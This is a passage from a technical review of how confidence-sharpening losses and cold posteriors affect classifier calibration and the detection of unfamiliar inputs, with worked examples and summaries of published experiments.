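Rounding is an exception. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence of a ten-class network becomes exactly 1 once its top logit leads all the others by about 20, and confidence cannot rank inputs that tie at 1. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) list such ties among the reasons why confidence can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, though they found that ties did no harm in networks with ordinary training on five image datasets. But the encouraging loss produced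 margins of about 50 on CIFAR-10, far above the level at which ties occur. A drop in AUROC after such sharpening might be partly due to rounding, which repeating the ranking with softened logits would help check.

### Why logits keep growing

Even the plain likelihood loss has no finite best logit once a model can classify all its training examples correctly. For a single example with logit z and probability p on the correct label, training raises z at a rate equal to the gradient, 1 − p. When z is large, this rate is close to e^(−z), so z keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly, roughly as the logarithm of training time.

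Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers with any number of training examples, provided that some linear boundary separates the classes. The weight vector behaves like

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all.

Here ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Many boundaries would classify the training set perfectly, but gradient descent converges to this one from any starting point, even though the loss has no explicit margin term.

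They also trained a convolutional network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, without a sharpening term. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the likelihood loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes but was more confident in those it still made.

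With the full encouraging loss, the push on the logit z is constant, so z grows in proportion to time t instead of ln t. Starting from zero with the same step size, a logit takes about 22,000 units of time to reach 10 under the plain loss, compared with 10 units under the full encouraging loss. With Zhao and colleagues' cut-off of 0.00001, the extra push from an example ends when its logit reaches about 11.5 in the two-class case, although harder examples can keep raising the logits of easier ones.

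The result for linear classifiers assumes that the gradient decays exponentially as the logit grows. The conservative encouraging loss with LE = 0.75 satisfies this assumption. Its gradient near p = 1 is five times that of the likelihood loss, so the logit grows like ln(5t), or ln t + 1.6, and the weights end up pointing in the same direction as under the likelihood loss. The full encouraging loss, which has no cut-off, does not satisfy the assumption. For two classes it equals −z on every correctly labelled example, so its gradient is constant in z, and gradient descent moves the weights steadily along the average of the inputs, with the signs of the negative examples reversed.

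This difference can affect confidence away from the training data. Suppose the positive examples are (1, 0) and (2, 4), and the negative ones are their mirror images, (−1, 0) and (−2, −4). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), so under the plain loss w2 levels off, and so does the confidence at (0, 5). Under the full encouraging loss, the weights grow in the direction (1.5, 2), and the logit at (0, 5) grows without limit. Both models classify the same training set perfectly, but the sharpening term has changed which function training produces as well as how large its logits are.

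Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied the opposite case, a penalty on large logits. With a weight of 0.99 on the likelihood loss and 0.01 on the squared logit, each example has a finite target logit of about 2.8, or 94% confidence. They found that introducing even a weak penalty abruptly changes the direction of the weights, and that strengthening it then mostly changes their length.

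It is unclear how much of this carries over to deep networks. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to such networks only in special cases, and they show that Adam, a popular optimiser, does not converge to the maximum-margin direction even for a linear model. Practitioners also stop training after a finite time and often use weight decay, either of which limits how large the weights grow.

### Certainty far from the data

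The best-known theoretical result on confidence far from the training data does not depend on the loss at all. It concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region the logits are linear functions of the input x:

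f(x) = Vx + a.

V has one row for each class, and both V and a differ from region to region. By the theorem, if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the confidence at αx approaches 1 as the scaling factor α grows without limit.

The proof follows the ray αx from the origin through x as α grows. The regions are convex, so the ray can't re-enter one it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, each class's logit is a straight-line function of α, with a slope equal to the product of its row of V with x. The rows differ, so two classes can tie for the largest slope only along exceptional directions. Otherwise, the logit of the class with the largest slope exceeds every other logit by an amount that grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

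Suppose there are two classes and the lead is 0.2α − 3. The confidence is 88% at α = 25 and 99.9% at α = 50. If all the logits are doubled, confidence reaches 99.9% at about α = 32. So a sharpening term can make a network certain closer to the data, but the plain loss also leads to certainty. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing all the slopes by the same constant doesn't change which one is steepest.

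Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by α until the network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They also proved that a radial basis function network's prediction approaches an even split far from the training data, because its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples and every bump shrinks towards zero with distance. By their formula, doubling all the logits adds only (ln 2)/γ to the squared distance at which the network is guaranteed to be close to an even split, where a larger γ means narrower bumps. Far from the training data, the choice of architecture therefore matters much more than the strength of any sharpening term.

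*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear as inputs move away from the origin in any direction. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) let a single feature grow while the rest stay fixed, as might happen if a clinic recorded one blood value in the wrong unit. Under mild conditions, the uncertainty of a network, or of an average over several networks, settles at a fixed level instead of continuing to rise.

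### What the theorem leaves out

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and an image therefore can't be multiplied by an arbitrary α. Still, when they clipped the scaled noise to the allowed brightness range, the ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images, on all four datasets. Because this procedure is designed to find images that cause overconfidence, it doesn't show how often such images would occur in use.

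The theorem also does not constrain confidence on unfamiliar inputs that are close to the training data. For example, a picture of a fox is about as bright as a picture of a dog, so the two differ mainly in their direction from the origin, not their distance from it.

Many current networks use smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU, which behaves like ReLU for large inputs but has no corner. Rocha and colleagues warn that results for ReLU networks don't automatically extend to these networks. In their test, a GELU network's errors grew without limit on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. The test measured how well the network fitted a curve, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence.

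### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Confidence works moderately well for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which it couldn't do if networks became more certain with every step away from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) help to explain why in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become stranger, a network's outputs tend to move towards one constant, which they call the optimal constant solution. It is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For the likelihood loss, it consists of the class frequencies in the training set, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%.

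They tested this on eight image and text datasets, with three different losses. To measure how much a test set differed from the training set, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant. One of the losses made the network predict its own margin of error, and that margin widened on less familiar inputs, which would not have happened if the outputs had merely shrunk towards zero.

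Their explanation is that each layer learns to respond to patterns in the training inputs. A strange input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, the constants that each layer adds, dominate the output. The biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant. Their theorem supports part of this account by showing that, for deep ReLU networks and inputs of limited size, the final output stays large only for signals along a narrow range of directions. They hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs usually miss those directions, and their measurements support this.

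Pearce and colleagues reached a similar view by testing a digit classifier on 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns with the highest confidence all had digit-like features. They argue that two-dimensional diagrams of runaway confidence are misleading, because in two dimensions the obvious way to make an input unfamiliar is to magnify it.

Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs away from the constant, as did speckled noise on photographs of faces when the task was to predict age. They suspect that the network responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. Outputs that do move towards the constant can also stop well short of it. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on images of house numbers, while an even split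 across the ten classes would be 10%.

The two results are compatible because they concern different ways an input can be unfamiliar. In the formula Vx + a, making the input larger without changing its direction makes Vx larger, and confidence tends to 1. Turning the input towards directions that V maps to zero makes Vx smaller, so the output approaches the constant a. Both happen in the two-weight model with w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, where confidence is 0.99995 at (5, 0) and 0.50 at (0, 5). At (0.1, 5) confidence is only 0.55, but multiplying that input by 100 gives (10, 500), where confidence is again almost 1.

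### The constant that a sharpened loss favours

Kang and colleagues did not test a sharpening term, but their definition of the best constant forecast applies to any loss. For two classes, the earlier table of best forecasts gives this constant. If 80% of all training examples are cats, it assigns cat a probability of 0.80 under the likelihood loss but 1 under the full encouraging loss. A network that drifted towards the encouraging loss's constant would become more confident on unfamiliar inputs.

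The result is milder with ten equally common classes. The best constant prediction is still 10% for each class under the full encouraging loss, under inverse focal loss with γ = 2 and under an entropy penalty with β = 0.5. A constant that concentrates on one class gets the encouraging loss's large bonus only one time in ten, and the likelihood term penalises it the other nine times. With an entropy penalty of β = 1, however, the best constant puts about 73% on one class and 3% on each of the others. Its average loss is 4.36, compared with 4.61 for the even split, and the data don't determine which class gets the 73%.

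We don't know whether the biases of a sharpened network would approach these values. Even if the constant stays at an even split, a sharpened network may remain further from it than an unsharpened one on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an unfamiliar picture produces a tenth of the margin that a familiar one does, and the other nine classes are tied. If the familiar margin is 15, the unfamiliar picture has a margin of 1.5 and a confidence of 33%. If the familiar margin is 50, as in the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained with the encouraging loss, the unfamiliar picture has a margin of 5 and a confidence of 94%. This assumes that sharpening scales both margins by the same factor. The model with the shared weight s departed from this somewhat, since its unfamiliar logit grew by a factor of 1.66 while the familiar one doubled.

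## Do image classifiers trained to be more confident do worse on unfamiliar inputs?

Classifiers trained with the plain likelihood loss are already overconfident on unfamiliar pictures, so only overconfidence beyond that level can be attributed to adding a term that sharpens predictions. Most experiments with these terms measured either calibration on familiar pictures or how well the networks separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Very few recorded how confident the networks were on unfamiliar pictures.

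### What the plain loss does by itself

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained an 18-layer network on some kinds of images in a dataset and tested it on kinds left out of training. The classes stayed the same, so every test image still had a right answer. In one task, the network learned to tell men's faces from women's using people aged 18 to 59, then classified children and older people. In the other tasks, it classified new breeds as cats or dogs, and new species as mammals, birds, fish, or a combined class of reptiles and amphibians.

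| Task | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, new ages | 97.2% | 85.3% | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| Cats and dogs, new breeds | 98.4% | 90.5% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| Animals, new species | 89.6% | 70.9% | 4.8% | 18.7% |

If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). On faces, average confidence would then be 98.5% for familiar ages and 96.2% for unfamiliar ones, a drop of about 2 points, while accuracy fell by 12 points.

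Li and Hoiem also counted errors among predictions made with at least 99% confidence. In a calibrated network, fewer than 1% of these would be wrong. For face images, these predictions were 12 times more likely to be wrong when the person's age was unfamiliar to the network than when it was familiar.

Unfamiliar pictures don't always raise ECE this much. In a fourth task, the network had to detect 20 kinds of object. The unfamiliar photographs came from the same website as the familiar ones, but a different research group had collected them. ECE rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%, even though the network became much worse at finding the objects.

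Temperature scaling helped less on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones. With a temperature fitted to familiar faces, ECE fell from 1.3% to 0.4% for familiar ages but only from 10.9% to 8.7% for unfamiliar ones. A higher temperature would generally have lowered the likelihood loss on unfamiliar pictures with little harm on familiar ones, but there was no reason to choose it based on the familiar pictures alone.

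A more flexible method ran into the same problem. It used a separate detector to score how novel each picture looked, and set the temperature to

T = T0 + T1 × novelty.

Fitting this method on familiar pictures usually gave T1 = 0, which is ordinary temperature scaling. When Li and Hoiem fitted both numbers on a mixture that included unfamiliar faces, the likelihood loss was 0.297, versus 0.328 for a single temperature fitted on the same mixture. The method could work, but only if it was fitted with examples of the unfamiliar pictures.

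### Training for longer

The likelihood loss keeps raising the logits after a network has fitted all its labels, so training for longer makes predictions more confident even without an added loss term.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). ECE on held-out pictures was lowest at epoch 60. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while ECE climbed. On the test set, the finished network reached 94.6% accuracy, with an ECE of 3.4%. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model, on multiple-choice science questions. Between an early and a late stage of fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% and its ECE from 2.8% to 6.3%.

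Longer training may not be the only cause of the later rise in ECE. The CIFAR-10 recipe also cut the optimiser's step size to a fifth at epoch 60, exactly when ECE was lowest. Smaller steps let a network fit its training pictures more closely, which could explain part of the rise.

Xie and colleagues also grouped the CIFAR-10 pictures by whether the network's predictions for them were certain or uncertain at epoch 60. By the end of training, the average confidence of the uncertain group was nearly as high as that of the certain group. This suggests that the network's confidence no longer indicated which pictures were hard.

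The logits may still hold that information. For each training picture, Wang and colleagues recorded the epoch from which a network classified it correctly until the end of training. In networks trained with the plain loss, the final top logits still differed visibly between pictures learned early and those learned late. Both findings can be true because softmax turns large differences between logits into tiny differences in confidence. With two classes, a gap of 7 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.999, and a gap of 12 gives 0.99999. This difference in confidence barely changes an average but can still affect a ranking.

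To test whether the early uncertainty was worth keeping, Xie and colleagues saved the network at epoch 60 and trained a new one with two extra penalties. One kept the new network's predictions close to the saved network's, and the other kept them close to what the saved network's features implied. On CIFAR-10, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.4% to 0.5% with almost no change in accuracy. With a later network as the reference, ECE was 2.1%.

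The penalties also improved separation slightly. AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 pictures rose from 0.874 to 0.892, and the average gain over four pairs of datasets was 0.013. This is indirect evidence that long training harms separation, because the comparison is between two finished networks and the penalties may have changed more than the amount of sharpening. Running the same test on the epoch-60 network would have given more direct evidence.

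But reducing overconfidence on familiar pictures does not reliably make them easier to separate from unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues also tested four other calibration methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All four reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.5% to between 1.4% and 2.1%, but AUROC for separating these photographs from CIFAR-10 fell from 0.85 to between 0.81 and 0.83.

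Their language-model experiments come closer to measuring confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions and tested it on questions about everyday situations. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new questions was 72.1% and ECE was 25.4%. With the two penalties, accuracy was 73.1% and ECE was 12.5%. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, average confidence was about 98% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86% with the penalties. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model about 12 points more confident on unfamiliar questions than fine-tuning with the penalties did, without making it more accurate.

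### The encouraging loss

The encouraging loss adds a bonus that grows with the probability of the correct label. Zhao and colleagues tested whether networks trained with it could detect unfamiliar pictures. One network, trained on handwritten digits, had to distinguish them from pictures of clothing. The other, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, had to distinguish ImageNet photographs from those in iNaturalist 2018, which cover 8,142 species.

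| Training loss | Digits or clothing: AUROC | Digits or clothing: FPR95 | ImageNet or iNaturalist: AUROC | ImageNet or iNaturalist: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 0.957 | 20.9% | 0.765 | 75.4% |
| Encouraging loss | 0.980 | 8.7% | 0.784 | 71.9% |

Separation improved in both tests, even though the same loss had worsened calibration on familiar CIFAR-10 pictures.

The text of the paper gives a different result for digits and clothing, a fall in FPR95 from 8.10% to 0.95%. Those numbers match a comparison in which both networks also used label smoothing, except that the table for that comparison gives the second figure as 0.98%.

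In the same table, label smoothing alone improved separation about as much as the encouraging loss did, reducing FPR95 on digits and clothing from 20.9% to 8.1%. This result is more surprising because label smoothing restrains confidence on the training pictures, while the encouraging loss rewards it. Whether a loss encourages or discourages confidence is evidently a poor guide to how it affects separation.

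To get all of these figures, Zhao and colleagues ranked the pictures by minimum conditional energy, which is minus the largest logit, rather than by confidence. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while this score depends on their absolute level. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 8 give the same confidence as logits of 4, 2 and 2 (0.79), but their scores are −10 and −4. A network could therefore get better at separating pictures by largest logit without getting better at separating them by confidence.

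The formula for the full encouraging loss helps to explain why the largest logit would be a useful score. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, the loss can be rewritten as

loss = −z_y + ln(sum of e^(z_k) over the other classes k).

In the plain loss, the sum includes the correct class, so raising that class's logit, z_y, also raises the second term and cancels much of the benefit. The encouraging loss removes this cancellation, so training pushes z_y up on familiar pictures. The largest logit on an unfamiliar picture may rise less, because the model isn't trained on that picture.

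Zhao and colleagues compared three scores on ImageNet and iNaturalist: the largest logit, the free energy (which combines all the logits) and ordinary confidence. With LE = 0.75, the conservative version of the loss did better than the plain loss on all three. Its FPR95 of 71.9% was also lower than the plain loss's best result with any score, 75.1%. For the full loss, they report an improvement only with the largest logit and the free energy. This implies that ordinary confidence separated the pictures no better with the full loss than with the plain loss, and may have separated them worse.

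A moderate bonus improved separation by confidence, but the strongest bonus apparently did not. One possible reason is rounding, since very large logits can produce many confidences of exactly 1. Another is that the full loss changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The improvement from the moderate bonus may also have little to do with confidence. The encouraging loss made the ImageNet network slightly more accurate, and better features could help it detect unfamiliar pictures whatever the size of its logits. The iNaturalist test is also imperfect because ImageNet has many animal classes. Some of the "unfamiliar" photographs may show an animal that the network can name correctly, and high confidence in those would not be a mistake.

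Zhao and colleagues also report energies "out of the data", by which they mean energies of the wrong classes for a familiar picture, not energies for unfamiliar pictures. On CIFAR-10, the average correct logit rose from 15.1 with the plain loss to 54.5 with the full encouraging loss, while the largest wrong-class logit rose from 6.2 to 11.7. The loss therefore did more than multiply every logit by the same number, but these figures don't measure what happened on unfamiliar pictures.

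### Inverse focal loss

Inverse focal loss gives more weight to examples whose labelled class already has a high probability. Wang and colleagues found that it raised expected calibration error (ECE) in most cases before any correction, and that strengthening the loss raised the temperature needed to correct the networks. Both results confirm that the networks became more overconfident on familiar pictures.

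After temperature scaling, models trained with inverse focal loss were better calibrated than those trained with the plain loss on only two of the four datasets tested. On the newsgroup posts, ordinary focal loss at a mild setting did best.

The result after temperature scaling also matters for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a sharpening term only doubled every logit. The best temperature for familiar pictures would double too, and dividing by it would give every input, including pictures of foxes, the same confidence as a network trained with the plain loss. Any difference that remains after temperature scaling must come from some logits having grown more than others.

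Wang and colleagues did not test this on unfamiliar pictures. They left such distribution shifts to future work, and wrote that behaviour under them "might be most important in practice".

A study by Zhou and colleagues, first released in 2025, also tested inverse focal loss only on familiar pictures. The best temperature was higher for inverse focal loss than for the plain loss in eight of the ten combinations of network and dataset, and the same in the other two. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not find that inverse focal loss had a benefit after temperature scaling. For the 50-layer network, calibration error after scaling was 3.6% with inverse focal loss and 2.6% with the plain loss on CIFAR-10, and 3.8% and 1.7% respectively on CIFAR-100.

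The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on held-out images, which tends to exclude the most overconfident stages of training. Their plain-loss networks on CIFAR-10 needed calibration temperatures of only 1.0 to 1.2, while the 32-layer network that Wang and colleagues trained with the plain loss needed about 2.5. The two groups' networks therefore differed a lot in overconfidence even without a sharpening term.

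Another loss in the newer study shows that giving confident examples more weight isn't enough to make a network overconfident. This loss ranks examples by the network's confidence in its own answers and gives the most confident ones the largest weights. ECE was lower than with the plain loss in eight of the ten combinations, although accuracy usually fell too.

The earlier example of smudged pictures, 80% of them labelled "cat", suggests why. If the network assigns each picture a 0.8 probability of "cat", the ranking loss weights them all equally, so the best forecast stays at 0.8, provided training treats the weights as fixed. Inverse focal loss with γ = 1 gives a weight of 1.8 to the pictures labelled "cat" and 1.2 to those labelled "dog". This increases the effective share of cats to 86% and raises the forecast. A loss sharpens predictions if it gives more weight to examples whose labels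 match the network's prediction, and the ranking loss does not do that.

### Better separation with more overconfidence

A network can become more confident on unfamiliar pictures and still separate them better from familiar ones, if its logits grow even faster on the familiar ones. Suppose a ten-class digit network gives its top class a higher logit than the other nine, which are tied. In the table, sharpening triples this lead on digits and doubles it on unfamiliar pictures of clothing.

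| Picture | Lead before | Confidence before | Lead after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 9 | 0.999 | 27 | above 0.999999 |
| Untidy digit | 5 | 0.943 | 15 | 0.999997 |
| Coat | 6 | 0.978 | 12 | 0.99994 |
| Shoe | 3 | 0.691 | 6 | 0.978 |

Before sharpening, the network was more confident about the coat than about the untidy digit, so the AUROC was 0.75. Afterwards it was more confident about both digits than about either item of clothing, so the AUROC rose to 1. But its average confidence on the clothing also rose, from 0.83 to 0.99, even though it misclassified both items.

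A post office might sort letters automatically when the network's confidence is at least 0.95 and send the rest to a clerk. The coat would pass this filter both before and after sharpening, but the shoe would pass only after. Sharpening would therefore leave the post office worse off unless it raised its threshold to between 0.99994 and 0.999997. With that threshold, the sharpened network would make no mistakes on these four pictures, which no threshold could achieve before sharpening.

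A new threshold would not help a person who reads the confidence as a chance of being right, because the number itself is wrong.

A researcher who only wants to find the 100 least familiar pictures in a collection can rank them without a threshold or calibrated probabilities. The sharpened network is better for this, unless sharpening raises the logits on unfamiliar pictures faster than on familiar ones. In that case the ranking gets worse, and refitting a threshold cannot fix it.

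The encouraging-loss results fit the table's pattern of better separation. Zhao and colleagues did not report average confidence on the clothing images, so we can't tell whether it also rose, as it does in the table.

### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies described here varied only the strength of a sharpening term and reported both confidence and separation on unfamiliar pictures. The encouraging-loss experiments come closest, with three strengths, counting the plain loss as zero. They measured calibration on CIFAR-10 and digits, and separation on digits and ImageNet, but they didn't measure average confidence on unfamiliar pictures.

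A better experiment would train the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 at five strengths of the encouraging loss, from zero to the full bonus. Each strength would need several step sizes and several runs from different random starting weights, because the training images only partly determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar ones. The step size matters because the full loss produces larger gradients than the plain one. Zhao and colleagues found that halving the step size raised the full loss's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.8% to 76.4%. With a single step size, a poor result could be due to a poorly chosen step size instead of the bonus.

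The unfamiliar pictures should include blurred versions of the test photographs, new breeds of the animals in the training set, objects from classes outside it, and random noise. The experiment should report average confidence on all of them, and accuracy on the blurred photographs and new breeds. It should compute AUROC separately from confidence and from the largest logit, recording confidence to enough decimal places to avoid ties at 1. Saving each network at several stages of training would show whether a strong bonus has any effect that longer training with the plain loss does not.

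The most informative comparison would be between the sharpened network and a plain-loss network whose logits are multiplied by a constant after training. The constant would be chosen so that both networks have the same average confidence on held-out familiar pictures. If they were also equally confident on the unfamiliar pictures of foxes, the sharpening term would have had the same average effect there as simple scaling. If the sharpened network were more confident on foxes, the term would have had an extra effect on unfamiliar pictures. If it were less confident, the term would have acted mainly on familiar ones.

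The experiment would take little compute. Zhao and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 in about five hours with one graphics card. Testing five strengths and three step sizes, with five repetitions of each combination, would take 75 runs, or about 16 days on that card.

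## What happens when a model that estimates its own uncertainty is sharpened?

An ordinary classifier's probabilities do not distinguish noise in the labels from gaps in the model's knowledge. Two kinds of methods try to measure the gaps separately. Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many networks, and evidential networks output a number for how much evidence supports their probabilities. Both have a setting that controls how certain the predictions are, and researchers often choose more certainty because it improves results on familiar data.

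### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to every possible set. It starts from a prior, a distribution that the researcher chooses before training, usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. It multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability that a set of weights gives to all the training labels. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior:

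posterior ∝ likelihood × prior.

The method classifies a picture by drawing networks from the posterior and averaging their probabilities. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024), the reason for averaging is that many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly but disagree on new inputs. The prediction of a single network doesn't show that disagreement.

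The earlier model with the logit w1·x1 + w2·x2 shows how this can protect against overconfidence. Its training inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), contain no information about w2. With w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, its confidence at (1, 5) is 0.88. If w1 stays at 2 but w2 is drawn from its prior, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, some of the resulting networks give the positive class a probability near 1 at that input and others give it a probability near 0. The average is only 0.65.

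Single ReLU networks become certain of their predictions far from the training data. Averaging several networks can also offset this, as long as they become certain of different classes. If they all make the same mistake, the average is as overconfident as its members. Standard priors can also make Bayesian networks perform much worse when the inputs shift, according to work cited in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022).

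### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1. This raises both the likelihood and the prior to that power. Some researchers raise only the likelihood, which gives a cold likelihood.

Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and the prior treats every probability of heads as equally likely. The posterior has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With T = 0.1, each toss counts ten times, as if there had been 80 heads in 100 tosses. The mean becomes 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.04, although nobody has tossed the coin again. (A flat prior stays flat at any power, so a cold posterior and a cold likelihood are the same here.)

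The single most likely value is 0.8 at both temperatures. Likewise, when one network is trained without a prior or weight decay, cooling the likelihood only multiplies the loss by 1/T, so the best fit doesn't change. With weight decay, cooling only the likelihood makes the decay relatively weaker and moves the best fit. Cooling therefore mainly narrows the spread of networks around the best fit, and their average becomes more confident because their predictions differ less.

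The name "cold posterior effect" comes from *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), which reported that deep networks predicted held-out data poorly at T = 1 and significantly better at lower temperatures. This was surprising because T = 1 should be best when the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact.

### The case for cooling

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the standard method assumes far too much label noise. Suppose there are 100 classes and the prior treats all possible class probabilities for a picture as equally likely. After one label, the expected probability of the labelled class is only 2/101, or about 2%. At temperature T the label counts as 1/T labels, and the expected probability becomes

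(1 + 1/T)/(100 + 1/T),

which is 50.5% at T = 0.01. A real prior over weights does not treat all class probabilities as equally likely, so these numbers are only a guide.

The labels in CIFAR-10 and similar datasets are carefully curated and contain few errors, so treating them as unreliable is a mistake that sharpening corrects. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues similarly that relabelling the training pictures would provide little new information, and that a colder posterior can better reflect this belief.

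Data augmentation, the routine practice of training on flipped or shifted copies of each picture, makes the underfitting worse. Kapoor and colleagues show that if each picture has K copies, the usual sampling method raises the likelihood of each copy to the power 1/K. A temperature of 1/K undoes this, but then near-identical copies count as independent observations.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concluded that cooling was unnecessary and could hurt, and that it had seemed to help largely because of data augmentation. But Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, left augmentation out and still found that cooling helped. This cold posterior effect was strong in methods that approximate the posterior by an independent bell curve for each weight and weaker in methods that keep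 a collection of whole networks, so the approximation matters as well. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits.

On this view, sharpening makes an underconfident model fit its training data properly. Sharpening is usually harder to justify for a network trained with the plain likelihood loss, because such networks tend to be overconfident already.

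### A prior that rewards confidence

Marek and colleagues looked for a prior that would have the same effect as cooling. Their confidence prior multiplies the posterior, for each training picture, by

(highest predicted probability)^(1/T − 1).

The ordinary likelihood contributes a factor of p, the probability of the labelled class. If the network's top class is the labelled one, the confidence reward contributes p^(1/T − 1), and the product is p^(1/T), which is the cold likelihood. On correctly classified pictures, cooling the likelihood is therefore the same as adding an explicit reward for confidence.

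The cold likelihood and the confidence prior differ on misclassified pictures. Suppose T = 0.5 and a network assigns probability 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog". If the label is "cat", both methods contribute a factor of 0.81. If the label is "dog", the cold likelihood contributes 0.01 and the confidence prior 0.09, so the confidence prior penalizes the mistake less.

This changes the best forecast for the smudged pictures, 80% of which have the label "cat". The best single forecast is still 0.8 under a cold likelihood, but it is 1 − 0.2T under the confidence prior, or 0.98 at T = 0.1. So for a single network that cannot tell the pictures apart, only the confidence prior acts as a sharpening term. Once a network fits every label, both methods just multiply its likelihood loss by 1/T.

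In practice the confidence prior is unusable, because sampling methods get stuck at weights that make the network confident in wrong classes. Marek and colleagues therefore also tested a prior that rewards very small probabilities. With augmentation on CIFAR-10, this prior raised test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the result of a cold posterior. But when there are three classes, it oddly rewards a near-even split between two of them, with almost no probability on the third, more than a prediction that gives one class 99%.

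Kapoor and colleagues proposed a related prior. They want the model to be confident on the training data, but they do not expect every possible input to deserve a confident classification.

### Do clean labels justify certainty elsewhere?

A clean label identifies the class of one picture but gives much less information about pictures unlike that one, so low label noise does not justify low epistemic uncertainty on all inputs.

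The distinction is exact in linear regression. Suppose a model that predicts a number, w1·x1 + w2·x2, is trained on the same two inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each weight has a prior variance of 1. The table shows the variance of the prediction, excluding the variance of the noise itself.

| | At (1, 0), familiar | At (0, 5), unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1, no cooling | 0.33 | 25 |
| Noise variance 0.1, no cooling | 0.048 | 25 |
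| Noise variance 1, cold likelihood with T = 0.1 | 0.048 | 25 |
| Noise variance 1, cold posterior with T = 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.5 |

Cooling the likelihood has the same effect as assuming the data are less noisy. It makes the model more confident at (1, 0) but doesn't change its confidence at (0, 5), where the prediction depends only on w2. Cooling the whole posterior also narrows the prior, which reduces the uncertainty about w2 without any data on it. In the classifier with w1 fixed at 2, a cold posterior with T = 0.1 raises the average confidence at (1, 5) from 0.65 to 0.80.

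Kapoor and colleagues found that cooling only the likelihood produced the same benefit on familiar data as cooling the whole posterior, so there may be little reason to cool the prior as well. But a cold likelihood can still affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs if they depend on weights the data informed. At (5, 0), it cuts the variance from 8.3 to 1.2, which is justified only if the same linear rule still holds there.

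### The right temperature depends on the input

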